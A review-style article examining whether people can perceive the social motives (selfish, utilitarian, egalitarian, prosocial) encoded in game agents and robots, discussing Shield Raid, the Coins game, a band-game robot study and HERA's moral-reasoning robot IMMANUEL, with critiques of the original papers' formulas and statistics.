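The names "perfect substitutes" and "Leontief" come from the economics of consumer goods. Perfect substitutes can replace each other, so a point for one person is as good as a point for the other. Leontief goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra points for one person add nothing unless the other gets them too. Andreoni and Miller call the preference for the highest total "utilitarian" and the preference for equal payoffs "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.

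All three are special cases of a single formula:

*U* = (*a* × *s*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *o*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on one's own points, and ρ determines how much an uneven outcome matters. Setting *a* to 1 gives the selfish function. When *a* is 0.5, the function ranks outcomes by their total if ρ is 1, and by the smaller payoff alone in the limit as ρ falls towards minus infinity. A single weight on the other person's reward, as in social value orientation, would not capture this concern for equality.

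Daylamani-Zad and Angelides print two of the formulas the wrong way round, giving the smaller payoff for perfect substitutes and the sum for Leontief. Checks with two budgets of 40 tokens confirm that the 2002 versions, shown above, are correct.

| Agent | Tokens kept if each is worth 1 kept, 3 given | Points (agent / partner) | Tokens kept if each is worth 3 kept, 1 given | Points (agent / partner) |
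|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 40 / 0 | 40 | 120 / 0 |
| Total-maximiser | 0 | 0 / 120 | 40 | 120 / 0 |
| Equal sharer | 30 | 30 / 30 | 10 | 30 / 30 |

When the recipient gains more than the giver gives up, the total-maximiser gives everything away, which produces the largest sum, 120. The equal sharer splits the payoffs evenly, which makes the smaller payoff as large as possible, 30.

When giving tokens away lowers the total, the total-maximiser keeps all 40, as the selfish agent does. A strict altruist would give away all 40 in both rounds.

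### Three reward functions

The researchers wrote the rewards in terms of *d*, the share of tokens the agent keeps. They rewarded the selfish agent with *d* itself, so keeping everything earns the maximum of 1. The equal sharer's reward is

1 − |*d* × *h* − (1 − *d*) × *g*|,

where *h* is the value of a token kept and *g* is the value of a token given. This also reaches 1 when both sides receive the same number of points. In the budget with cheap giving, that happens when *d* is 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3.

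The total-maximiser's reward is *d* when the price of giving is above a threshold and 1 − *d* when it is below. The article gives the threshold as 0, but a price is always positive, so an agent trained on the printed formula would keep everything in every round. The threshold should be 1. The trained agent switched between giving and keeping at that price, so the mistake is probably only in the article.

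When tokens are worth the same to both people, every split gives the same total, so a pure total-maximiser would have no preference. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides rewarded their agents for splitting evenly in this case. Andreoni and Miller report that, of the 11 students who always gave the tokens to whoever valued them more, six kept everything when the values were equal and only three always split evenly.

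Each agent trained separately on the 11 budgets from the human experiment and learned to earn the maximum reward. The researchers then ran the finished agents through all the budgets 50 times and confirmed that they behaved as intended. The encoded motives are therefore clearer than in Headleand's crowds, where every agent had a blend of three motives.

### Playing Shield Raid

The students played a game called Shield Raid with the agents, in which players protected only by a shield charge at turrets that shoot at them. The agent has a limited supply of energy and decides how much to pass to the student, who must then charge with that amount. A player whose shield runs out loses, but if either player reaches the tower, both win.

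This last rule makes motives harder to infer. An agent might keep the energy because it is selfish or because it has the better chance of winning for both of them. The agents' rewards in training depended only on how they divided the tokens, but a student could reasonably think that an agent cared about the result.

The 30 students were studying computing, games development or digital media at a UK university, and all played games regularly. They played ten rounds with each agent, in random order, with budgets drawn from the same 11. The researchers called the agents A, B and C. After each set of ten rounds, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven statements based on a questionnaire by Gomes, Paiva and colleagues (2013), in *Metrics for Character Believability in Interactive Narrative*. The table shows the averages.

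| Dimension | Selfish | Total-maximiser | Equal sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of its surroundings | 4.43 | 4.66 | 4.76 |
| Easy to understand | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Has a personality | 4.30 | 4.33 | 4.60 |
| Predictable | 4.23 | 3.60 | 4.26 |
| Coherent | 4.40 | 3.80 | 4.40 |
| Changes with experience | 3.06 | 4.20 | 4.36 |
| Social | 2.00 | 4.26 | 4.50 |
| Average | 3.84 | 4.19 | 4.50 |

None of the statements is about what the agent is trying to achieve. The closest one in the original questionnaire is about whether it is easy to understand what the character is thinking about. Players gave all three agents nearly the same high score on this, but the score measures only how well players felt they understood an agent. A player who was sure that the total-maximiser was moody would also have given it a high score.

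### Why the selfish agent came last

The selfish agent's low average comes almost entirely from two dimensions, "social" and "changes with experience". Without them, the averages are 4.36 for the selfish agent, 4.18 for the total-maximiser and 4.52 for the equal sharer, so the selfish agent moves into second place.

Passing energy was the main way an agent could help a player, so the selfish agent's low score for being social mostly shows that players noticed it gave them nothing. The score is evidence that they saw the encoded behaviour, but the researchers counted it as evidence that the agent was less believable.

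The scores for changing with experience are stranger, because training had ended before the game and each agent applied a fixed rule to every budget. Players still agreed that the total-maximiser and the equal sharer changed with experience, perhaps because the number of tokens these agents passed on varied with the budget. Players judged the selfish agent most accurately on this point, which lowered its believability score.

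Another problem is that Daylamani-Zad and Angelides averaged predictability with the other scores as if higher were always better. Gomes and colleagues warn that a character can be too predictable as well as too unpredictable. Under the original questionnaire's rule, one character counts as more believable than another only if it scores higher on at least one dimension, is not significantly worse on any other, and is not significantly closer to either extreme of predictability.

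Judging from the published averages and their spread, the equal sharer beats the selfish agent under this rule. This leaves aside a requirement about recognising emotions, which Shield Raid did not test. The other two comparisons have no winner. The total-maximiser was more social than the selfish agent but less coherent. The equal sharer scored higher than the total-maximiser on most dimensions, but its predictability was closer to the extreme.

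### Did players reward altruism?

Daylamani-Zad and Angelides place the three agents on a scale from selfishness to altruism, with the equal sharer at the top. Its position there depends on how one measures altruism. Over the full set of 11 budgets, the equal sharer and the total-maximiser each give away exactly half their tokens, though they differ in which tokens they give.

| Average per budget, in points | Selfish | Total-maximiser | Equal sharer |
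|---|---|---|---|
| Given up by the agent | 0 | 30 | 53 |
| Received by the partner | 0 | 61 | 39 |
| Total for both | 91 | 122 | 77 |

The equal sharer is the most altruistic agent if altruism is measured by sacrifice, and the total-maximiser is the most altruistic if it is measured by benefit to the partner. Only the ranking by sacrifice matches the order of the believability scores. When a token is worth 3 points if kept and 1 if given away, the equal sharer gives up 90 points to give its partner 30. By the utilitarian standard, it does worse than the selfish agent because it leaves the pair with a smaller total.

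The equal sharer also stops well short of strict altruism. When each token it gives is worth three points to its partner, it keeps 30 tokens that would have brought the partner another 90 points. The experiment therefore suggests that players found an egalitarian agent believable. It included no agent that gave everything away, so it can't show how believable they would have found an altruist.

The researchers support their interpretation with a regression, a statistical model that here relates players' ratings to the agent being rated. They conclude that altruism is linked to five of the seven dimensions and suggest adding it to believability questionnaires. But at least one published figure must be wrong. The agents' average ratings for ease of understanding differ by only 0.14, yet the regression gives a test statistic of 478. With 90 completed questionnaires and three agents, that statistic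 cannot exceed 198, so the calculation probably failed, and the averages are better evidence than the regression.

Players also stood to gain or lose from the agents they were judging. A player who receives no energy ten times in a row may rate an agent lower out of frustration. Headleand's viewers, who had nothing to gain from the crowds they watched, ranked believability in the opposite order, with egoists first and altruists last. But self-interest can't fully explain the Shield Raid scores, because the total-maximiser offered players more energy on average than the equal sharer did and still scored lower.

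### Could players see the price of giving?

The total-maximiser follows a simple rule, giving the energy to whoever gets more out of it, but players rated it the least predictable and least coherent of the three agents. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for players to recognise the pattern. Players may also have lacked the information they needed, since the article does not say that the game displayed the two values of a token. They may have known something about the budgets, though, because they reportedly thought the selfish agent was aware of "budget changes".

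The table shows what a player would receive if the game converts tokens into energy as the budgets specify.

| Price of giving | Number of budgets | From the selfish agent | From the total-maximiser | From the equal sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 to 50 |
| Exactly 1 | 3 | 0 | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 |
| Below 1 | 4 | 0 | 120 to 160 | 30 to 50 |

To a player who can't see the price, the total-maximiser appears to have no reason for giving a lot in one round and nothing in the next. The equal sharer always gives a similar amount, and this steadiness may explain its high predictability score as much as its fairness does.

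A player who can see the price could tell the agents apart after one expensive round and one cheap round. The total-maximiser acts like the selfish agent in four budgets and like the equal sharer in three, so only the four cheap budgets distinguish it from both. An observer who fails to recognise a utilitarian agent may therefore not be judging badly, because the agent's behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows what each choice costs and achieves.

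### Believed and actual generosity

The researchers compared the scores with how students played in the 2002 experiment, and were surprised that the scores did not match how people really play.

| | Selfish | Total-maximiser | Equal sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who fitted exactly | 22.7% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| Students who fitted exactly or most closely | 47.2% | 22.4% | 30.4% |
| Average believability of the agent | 3.84 | 4.19 | 4.50 |

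They conclude from this that designers who want human-like agents should sometimes copy how players think people behave rather than how people actually behave. The article says that the majority of the students were selfish, but the figure was 47.2%, and more than half of that group were only closer to selfishness than to the other two patterns. Andreoni and Miller also found that students gave more when tokens were worth more to the other person. On average, they gave away 12.8 of 40 tokens when each was worth three times as much to the other person, and 8.0 when each was worth a third as much. The equal sharer does the reverse, giving 10 tokens in the first case and 30 in the second.

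Economics students are also unrepresentative of people in general. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews experiments in which selfish people made up 29% to 58% of student samples but 5% to 20% of broad population samples. People who dislike inequality made up 7% to 12% of the students and 23% to 68% of the broad samples. A player whose expectations come from everyday life could reasonably find an equal sharer more familiar than an agent that never gives anything.

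The conclusion also assumes that players overestimate other people's generosity. Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested this by paying 205 people for accurate guesses about what dictators had given. The most common guess was an equal split. About 60% of guesses were that dictators gave at least 40% of the money, and only 10% to 15% were that they gave nothing. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the guesses did not differ significantly from what dictators gave. People guessed too high in the other two, when the stakes were large or the dictators were absent.

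People expect much less generosity when helping means paying. In *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2013), 120 people could take the most for themselves, give up one unit to add between two and seven to someone else's payoff, or give up one unit to reduce that payoff by as much. They expected others to take the selfish option 73% of the time, and others did so 72% of the time. Selfish participants expected selfishness 89% of the time, while those who favoured the total expected it 55% of the time.

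These experiments give little reason to think that people generally overestimate generosity. People expect equal sharing when someone simply divides a sum, but mostly expect selfishness when they can see what the helper would give up. If Shield Raid hid what the helper gave up, players would have seen something closer to a simple division, where most people expect an equal share.

Believability need not depend on how common a behaviour is, either. Players can find a miser convincing without thinking most people are misers. Some said the equal sharer behaved as they would, so they may have been comparing the agents with themselves. People do something similar when they predict what others will give. In the experiments by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, half of the dictators guessed that another dictator had given exactly what they had. The Shield Raid players never divided any energy themselves,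 so nobody can check whether those who preferred the equal sharer would have shared equally.

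## Learning agents that weigh a partner's reward

The Shield Raid players rated how believable each agent was, but not whether it meant well. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked players about this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They used reinforcement learning to train some agents to collect reward only for themselves and others to value a partner's reward as much as their own. Players rated the agents that valued a partner's reward much warmer, and were more willing to play again with agents they found warm. It is less clear whether players had recognised a motive or were responding to how the agent had treated them.

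Kevin McKee of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the experiments with Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske, two psychologists at Princeton. Research on first impressions suggests that people judge a stranger on two dimensions. Warmth is how good the stranger's intentions seem, and competence is how well the stranger can carry them out.

### The Coins game

In the game Coins, two players, each with their own colour, move around a small room where coins of both colours appear. A player collects a coin by stepping on it. When people played with the agents, each game lasted one minute, long enough for about 18 coins to appear.

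| Coin | Reward for the collector | Reward for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Collector's own colour | +1 | 0 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 |

A player earns a reward for taking any coin, but taking one of the partner's coins lowers the pair's total by 1. If both players take whatever coin is nearest, about half will be their partner's colour, and the pair's gains and losses will cancel out. When the selfish agents trained against each other, they soon learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's alone, so their combined score stayed around zero.

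### An angle that sets the partner's weight

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's reward relative to their own. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports that people who departed from self-interest in a game of repeated exchange also scored as more prosocial on this measure. In an artificial agent, the designer sets the orientation as an angle, θ, and trains the agent to maximise

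*U* = (own reward) × cos θ + (partner's reward) × sin θ.

With more than two players, the second term uses the average reward of the other players. The table shows what a coin is worth to agents with different angles.

| θ | Own coin | Partner's coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 26.6° | 0.89 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | −2.00 |

Taking the partner's coin is worth cos θ − 2 sin θ to the agent. This is zero when tan θ is 1/2, at about 27°, and negative at larger angles. This assumes the coin would otherwise stay on the floor. If the partner would pick it up and earn 1 point, leaving it is worth sin θ to the agent, and the threshold falls to about 18°. McKee and colleagues used only two angles, 0° for the selfish agents and 45° for those they called prosocial, so both thresholds give the same predictions for their agents.

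At 45° the two weights are equal, so the agent is a utilitarian. A strict altruist would have an angle of 90°, but the experiment had no such agent. Coins could have distinguished the two, because a utilitarian collects its own coins while a strict altruist leaves them for its partner, who gains a point from each. Players couldn't have worked out an agent's exact angle, because any agent between about 27° and 72° does best by taking its own coins and leaving its partner's. An agent would lose 2 points to let its partner gain 1 only if its angle were above 72°.

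The formula also requires the agent to know its partner's reward. A newer paper, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), deals with cooperation between agents that cannot observe their partners' rewards.

### Making an agent clumsy

To vary competence, McKee and colleagues gave half the agents a "trembling hand", which half the time replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one. The random move was sometimes the same as the chosen one, so a trembling agent made its chosen move about 60% of the time. Combining the two angles with steady and trembling hands gave four agents.

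In tests without people, the trembling hand made prosocial agents worse at avoiding their partner's coins and made selfish agents collect fewer coins overall. A player might therefore find a clumsy selfish agent less harmful than a skilful one.

### Three studies

All the participants lived in the United States, took part online and earned money for each point they scored. In the first two studies, each participant played 12 games, three with each agent. In the third, each played with only one agent. After each game, they rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the other two into a competence score. They don't say how they numbered the five answer options, but some averages are below 1, so the scale evidently ran from 0 to 4.

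| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Payoffs | as above | 2 points added to each | same as Study 2 |
| Warmth of prosocial agents | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Warmth of selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence of steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Competence of trembling agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Perceived warmth closely followed the encoded orientation. The gap in perceived warmth was 1.35 points even in Study 3, where participants played with the agent for only one minute. The screen listed the three most recent coins collected but no running totals, so players had to judge the agent from individual moves.

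Warmth and competence did not separate perfectly. In the first two studies, players found selfish agents slightly more competent than prosocial ones, and trembling agents slightly warmer than steady ones. The effect of trembling on warmth also depended on whether the agent was selfish or prosocial, which would make sense if trembling made selfish agents less harmful and prosocial agents less considerate.

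### Choosing a partner

Players in the first two studies said which of their last two partners they preferred. Their answers had no consequences for them, so they could give a polite answer or the one they thought the researchers wanted. In Study 3, participants chose whether to play another game with the same agent or alone, and then played that game for money. Anyone who picked the agent out of politeness had to spend another minute with it and might earn less. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) acknowledge in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, the journal version of the work, that paid choices reduce this problem but don't remove it. Participants also rated the agent before they learned that they would have a choice, so they could not have adjusted their ratings to justify their decision.

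The researchers compared three ways of predicting these preferences. The table shows R², which is higher when the predictions fit better.

| Prediction based on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the player met | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| The player's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |

In Study 3, each extra point a participant gave the agent for warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would play with it again. For example, one more point would raise a 50% chance to 68%. Warmth still predicted the choice when the researchers took the score into account, and it had a larger effect than the score in all three studies.

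Players' impressions of the agents also predicted their preferences better than which agent they had played with did. People who met the same agent must therefore have seen it differently, and those differences helped predict their choices. Some of the differences may reflect chance events, such as who happened to be near a coin. A good mood might also lead a player to rate an agent warmly and want to play with it again, without the rating causing the preference.

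In the first two studies, players preferred the agents they found less competent, once warmth was taken into account, although McKee and colleagues had expected the opposite. In Study 3, competence made no significant difference. The main text of the 2022 paper says that competence still predicted the choice in Study 3 after allowing for the score, but the paper's appendix and the 2024 version report that it did not. The 2024 version suggests that the instructions may have made the game seem competitive, leading players to mistake selfishness for skill. A selfish partner is also a more effective rival when it is skilful.

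*Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) found that people choosing a human worker put ability ahead of past prosocial behaviour. An employer benefits from a worker's skill, whereas a Coins player can lose points because of a partner's skill. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment by Eisenbruch and Roney in which generosity influenced people's choice of partner more than productivity did.

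Later work on warmth has mostly compared artificial partners with human ones. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review that pools many experiments, found that people see artificial partners as less likeable and competent than human ones, and treat them less generously. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game with 400 US residents. Participants trusted the AI partners less, especially those low in warmth. This result supports the link between warmth and willingness to rely on an agent, but the study didn't test whether people can perceive an encoded motive.

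### Selfishness mistaken for hatred

At the end of each study, participants described their partners in their own words. One wrote that a selfish agent was "really just wanting to gain the most points possible", which is almost exactly the agent's objective. Another felt a selfish agent was "taunting me", and a third called one "hateful and mean to me".

The last two descriptions attribute a motive the agents did not have. At 0°, the partner's reward has no weight, so the agent takes a coin only for the point it brings. Hatred would require a negative angle. At −45°, for example, an agent would gain from its partner's losses and would cross the room for the partner's coin even if one of its own were closer. Egoism and hatred both lead an agent to take the player's coins, and a warmth rating near zero is consistent with either.

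Players also offered different explanations for the prosocial agents' restraint. One remembered an agent as "too nice during the game" and felt bad about taking its points. Another thought an agent was "almost too cautious in going after coins", an explanation that doesn't involve concern for the partner. A third decided that an agent wasn't very smart, stole its coins because it was easy, and felt guilty afterwards.

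The researchers picked these comments as examples, so they don't show how common each interpretation was. They analysed the full set with software that measured how positive the language was, not which motives players mentioned. Players wrote more positively about agents they had rated as warm.

### A selfish robot in the band

In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) put a selfish and a prosocial robot in the same team. The 70 participants, aged 22 to 63, worked for a large energy company. Each sat at a touch screen with two robotic heads of the same design and played For The Record, a game in which the three players form a band and release five albums.

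Before each album except the first, every player adds a point to one of two skills, instrument or marketing. An instrument point gives the player another six-sided die to roll towards the album's quality. A marketing point gives the player another die to roll for personal income if the album succeeds. An album succeeds if its quality equals or exceeds a roll of two 20-sided dice, or three for the last two albums. After three failures, the band collapses and everyone loses all their money.

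One robot always improved its instrument skill and the other always improved its marketing. Each announced its choice aloud, but they otherwise spoke and moved similarly. The researchers programmed these motives as fixed rules, with no weights on anyone's welfare. The first rule also fits more than one motive, because even an egoist might improve its playing to avoid losing everything.

The researchers had secretly scripted the dice. Every band's first four albums failed, succeeded, failed and succeeded. The last album was a success for half the participants, whose team won, and a third failure for the others, whose team lost. The robots followed the same strategies and rolled the same numbers in both groups until the last album, so the result gave participants little new evidence about the robots' motives.

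| | Prosocial robot | Selfish robot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from 1 to 7 | 4.23 | 3.51 |
| Discomfort, from 1 to 7 | 1.90 | 2.90 |
| Preferred as a future partner after winning | 21 people | 14 people |
| Preferred as a future partner after losing | 34 people | 1 person |

Participants rated the prosocial robot warmer by about the same amount whether they had won or lost. After a loss, they almost unanimously preferred it as a future partner, but after a win the preference was small enough to be due to chance. They also rated the selfish robot as clearly less competent only if they had lost. Warmth ratings therefore tracked the robots' behaviour more consistently here than partner choice did. The choice was also hypothetical, since nobody played another game.

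The losing participants had good reason to blame the selfish robot. With fair dice, the prosocial robot would contribute an average of 17.5 to the last album and the selfish one 3.5. A participant would contribute 10.5 if they had divided their four improvements evenly, as 33 of the 70 did. The three contributions add up to 31.5, the same as the average roll the album had to match. If the selfish robot had also practised its instrument, the total would have averaged 45.5. Participants who won had taken the same risk but were less inclined to blame the robot for it.

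The difference in warmth was 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, much smaller than the 1.35 to 1.77 points on a five-point scale in Coins. One possible reason is that the selfish robot never took anything directly from the participant. Most participants had also chosen marketing at least once, so they may have found the robot's choices easy to understand.

In this game, the robots' announcements matched their actions. A follow-up study, *Walk the Talk!* (Correia, Chandra and colleagues, 2019), varied whether a robot's words matched its actions and found that a mismatch may affect how uncomfortable people feel with the robot.

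### Good intentions or good treatment?

In Coins, an agent that took a player's coin revealed something about its objective and also hurt the player. A low warmth rating could therefore mean that the player thought the agent cared only about itself, or that the player was reacting to losing points. Asking whether the agent was "well-intentioned" as well as "warm" did little to separate these explanations, because the two ratings were highly correlated (about 0.87, based on the reliability figure in Study 1).

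People can respond to how a partner treats them even when the partner has no motive to recognise. In *Human-robot cooperation in economic games*, participants tended to cooperate after the robot had cooperated and to stop when it stopped, although its choices were random.

The changed payoffs in Study 2 provide some evidence that warmth in Coins depended on more than points. The researchers added 2 points to every reward, so a player whose coin the agent took now got 0 instead of losing 2. A player also gained 2 points whenever the agent collected a coin of its own colour. Scores rose by about 27 points a game, yet the warmth ratings hardly changed. Players evidently did not rate agents by how many points they themselves ended up with. They may still have compared the 0 points they got for a taken coin with the 3 they would have earned by reaching it first.

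This change also altered the game more than the researchers acknowledge. They say that adding the same amount to every reward preserves the conflict between selfish and prosocial goals, but that is true only if somebody will collect the coin either way. If the coin would otherwise stay on the floor, taking it under the new payoffs gives the agent 3 points and leaves the partner's score unchanged, so even a utilitarian should take it. The agents seem to have trained under the original payoffs, which would explain why the prosocial ones kept leaving such coins alone.

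Researchers can test whether perceived warmth depends on an agent's motive by telling people the motive before the agent does anything to them. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) did this in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, as part of nine studies with 3,300 participants. They expected people to find an AI system warmer when its interests matched their own.

In one study, 154 people rated real systems, such as virtual assistants and chess programs, and gave higher warmth ratings to those they saw as sharing human interests. However, the item that measured shared interests appears to have been "good for society", which is already close to praise. Another study described an imaginary system called Rho to 901 people. Some read that its designers had made it find helping people rewarding, while others read that it found other goals rewarding, such as beating its opponents.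 The description changed perceived shared interests by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and that change raised warmth ratings by an estimated 0.09 points.

In the last study, the agent's motive could affect how many tokens the 1,040 participants ended up with. Each participant and an agent started with 10 tokens apiece and decided how many to pass to the other, who got five for every token passed. Participants first read what the agent's reward depended on and had to answer a question about it correctly. They then made their own choice and rated the agent before seeing what it had done. Agents with angles of 0°, 45° and 90° received average warmth ratings of 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

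At that point no agent had treated anyone well or badly, so the differences must have come from what participants believed about the agents' motives. Participants also passed more tokens to agents they had rated as warmer. After two rounds of seeing the agent's choices, the encoded angle explained 31% of the variation in warmth, up from 9%. Some of this increase may be a reaction to receiving tokens, but participants had also gained evidence that the description was true.

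The angles in this study did not encode the same motives as in Coins, because the researchers used a different formula:

*U* = (own reward) − 10,000 × |target angle − actual angle|

The actual angle is the one whose tangent equals the partner's reward divided by the agent's own. A target of 45° represents equal sharing here, because the agent avoids the penalty only if both players end up with the same amount. It therefore does best by passing as many tokens as its partner does. Under the formula in the Coins experiment, where 45° represents utilitarianism, the agent would pass all 10 tokens, because it loses 1 for each token and its partner gains 5.

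This study shows that people find an agent warmer when they believe it has a generous motive. Participants had read the motive, so the study did not test whether they could identify it. Players in Coins had to infer the motive from the agent's behaviour, but every agent that treated them well also had a prosocial objective. To separate motive from treatment, researchers would need an agent that leaves the player's coins alone for a selfish reason, for instance because it expects the player to retaliate. If players rated it as warm as the prosocial agent, their ratings would reflect how it treated them, or at least a failure to see its motive. Researchers could also have people watch an agent play with somebody else, as Headleand's viewers watched his crowds, so that they have no coins of their own to lose.

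## Machines that make utilitarian choices

The utilitarian agents described so far acted on wiring, built-in drives or what they had learned in training. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots, instead adds up the value of each option's consequences and then works out which options are permissible. It can also apply several moral principles to the same case. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) explains the method and describes IMMANUEL, a talking robot that uses it. Researchers have asked people how much blame robots deserve for such choices, but have rarely asked what motive people perceive.

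### One miner against four

A programmer gives HERA a model of the situation, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, and how good or bad each consequence is. In a story that several experiments use, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A robot can switch it onto a side rail, which will save the four but kill a miner working there. Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1. Lindner and colleagues' example has five people in danger, but this rule also works for four.

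| Option | The one miner | The four miners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | −1 | +4 | 3 |
| Do nothing | +1 | −4 | −3 |

The utilitarian principle permits an option only if no alternative has a higher total. The robot must therefore switch the train.

The table omits the robot's own welfare because the robot has nothing to lose. A strictly altruistic robot would therefore calculate the same totals as a utilitarian one, and an egoistic robot would have no preference. Viewers of Headleand's crowds often confused altruists with utilitarians, and in this dilemma the two would look the same.

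### Harm as a means

In a well-known variant, a runaway train is about to hit a group of workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge onto the track. With four workers, the totals are again 3 and −3, so the utilitarian principle requires the push. Many people who accept flipping the switch find pushing the man much harder to accept.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) formalises a rule that allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. To apply it, the program removes the harm from the model and checks whether the robot would still achieve its goal. If the miner on the side rail survived, the other four would still be safe, so his death is a side effect. If the man from the footbridge did not end up on the track, the workers would die, so his death is a means and the rule forbids the push.

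Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote a similar rule based on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as a means. It permits an action only if everyone the action uses as a means also benefits from its goal. A man may therefore have his leg amputated to save his life, because the person harmed also benefits.

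The result for the switch depends on who counts as a means. On a narrow reading, a person counts only if what happens to them helps to bring about the goal. On a broad reading, everyone affected by the action's direct consequences counts. The miner on the side rail is a means only on the broad reading. He gains nothing from the rescue, so flipping the switch is forbidden on that reading. The same definitions give the Kantian results for the push.

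| Principle | Switch the train | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | required | required |
| No harm as a means | permitted | forbidden |
| Kantian, narrow reading | permitted | forbidden |
| Kantian, broad reading | forbidden | forbidden |

An observer who sees a robot switch the train can rule out only the last of these principles. Seeing it push the man would rule out all but the first.

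Some sacrifices that look utilitarian are also compatible with other principles. In another of HERA's examples, a boat will sink unless the crew throws its heaviest passenger overboard. The principle of double effect forbids using harm as a means, but it permits this act in HERA's analysis. The passenger would drown with the others anyway, so by HERA's test the crew does not cause his death.

A real robot would have much more to calculate. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proved that checking whether a plan with several steps meets the utilitarian standard is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Checking that no step is forbidden in itself is easy by comparison. A utilitarian robot outside the laboratory would probably have to rely on estimates, and its mistakes could make its motive harder for observers to recognise.

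IMMANUEL is designed to say which principle it applied and why an action violates it. These explanations would reveal the encoded motive, so researchers testing whether people can infer it would have to turn them off. HERA would suit such a test because a robot could follow different principles while its face, voice and movements stayed the same. The experiments with IMMANUEL described next used scripted speech instead.

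### What people thought of IMMANUEL and its colleagues

In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), 30 students each talked with the robot IMMANUEL about four dilemmas. An experimenter sitting behind the student controlled the robot. IMMANUEL described situations that its "colleagues" had faced, asked what each colleague should do, and then revealed what the colleague had done. The students rated how much blame the colleague deserved, on a scale that evidently ran from 0 to 100.

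| Choice that the researchers called utilitarian | Students who wanted it | Median blame for it | Median blame for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the train to save four miners | 24 | 30 | 50 |
| Lie to an elderly man so that he exercises | 16 | 35 | 10 |
| Let a child watch a film the parent has forbidden | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| Give a cashier's mistaken overpayment to an orphanage | 3 | 70 | 0 |

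Wächter and Lindner added up the median blame ratings and got 215 for a robot that always makes the utilitarian choice and 60 for one that follows rules such as "do not lie" and "do not cause harm". They suggest that companion robots should follow rules or values instead of utilitarian calculations. But the film and overpayment scenarios account for 150 of the 215 points, and without them the totals are 65 and 60. In the mine scenario, median blame was lower for the utilitarian choice, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

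The researchers also assumed that a utilitarian babysitter would allow the film because the child would enjoy it, but a utilitarian could also count the parent's distress or the film's effect on the child. None of the students' arguments about the film mentioned maximising the child's happiness, whereas 13 of the arguments about the mine were mainly about how many people would die. The students may well have seen the robot that allowed the film as disobedient or careless, and blamed it for that.

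In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video about the footbridge dilemma, in which the robot IMMANUEL says it would push the man off the bridge to save the five people below. The robot spoke confidently in one version and hesitated in the other. Most viewers judged the push morally wrong, 73% after the confident version and 77% after the hesitant one.

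The viewers also rated the robot's warmth at about 1.6 out of 5 on average. No group saw it refuse to push, so the low score may reflect how people see a talking mechanical head as much as what they thought of its choice.

The 53 people who had never heard of such dilemmas blamed the hesitant robot more than the confident one, with median ratings of 5 and 3.5 out of 5. Stellmach and Lindner suggest that the hesitant robot may have seemed more human, or more aware of what it was about to do. Both robots made the same choice and stated the same reason, so blame can change even when the motive stays the same.

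### Robots in written stories

Most research on this subject uses stories about imaginary robots. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported two experiments in which 316 people read about a human or a robot facing a dilemma like the one in the mine. Readers expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the others. They also blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

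In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story. The text described the two robots identically, but one looked mechanical and the other like a person. The table shows the average blame in the first and third of their three experiments.

| Agent | Sacrifices one | Lets four die |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, first experiment | 24.0 | 31.4 |
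| Human, third experiment | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, third experiment | 33.6 | 38.7 |

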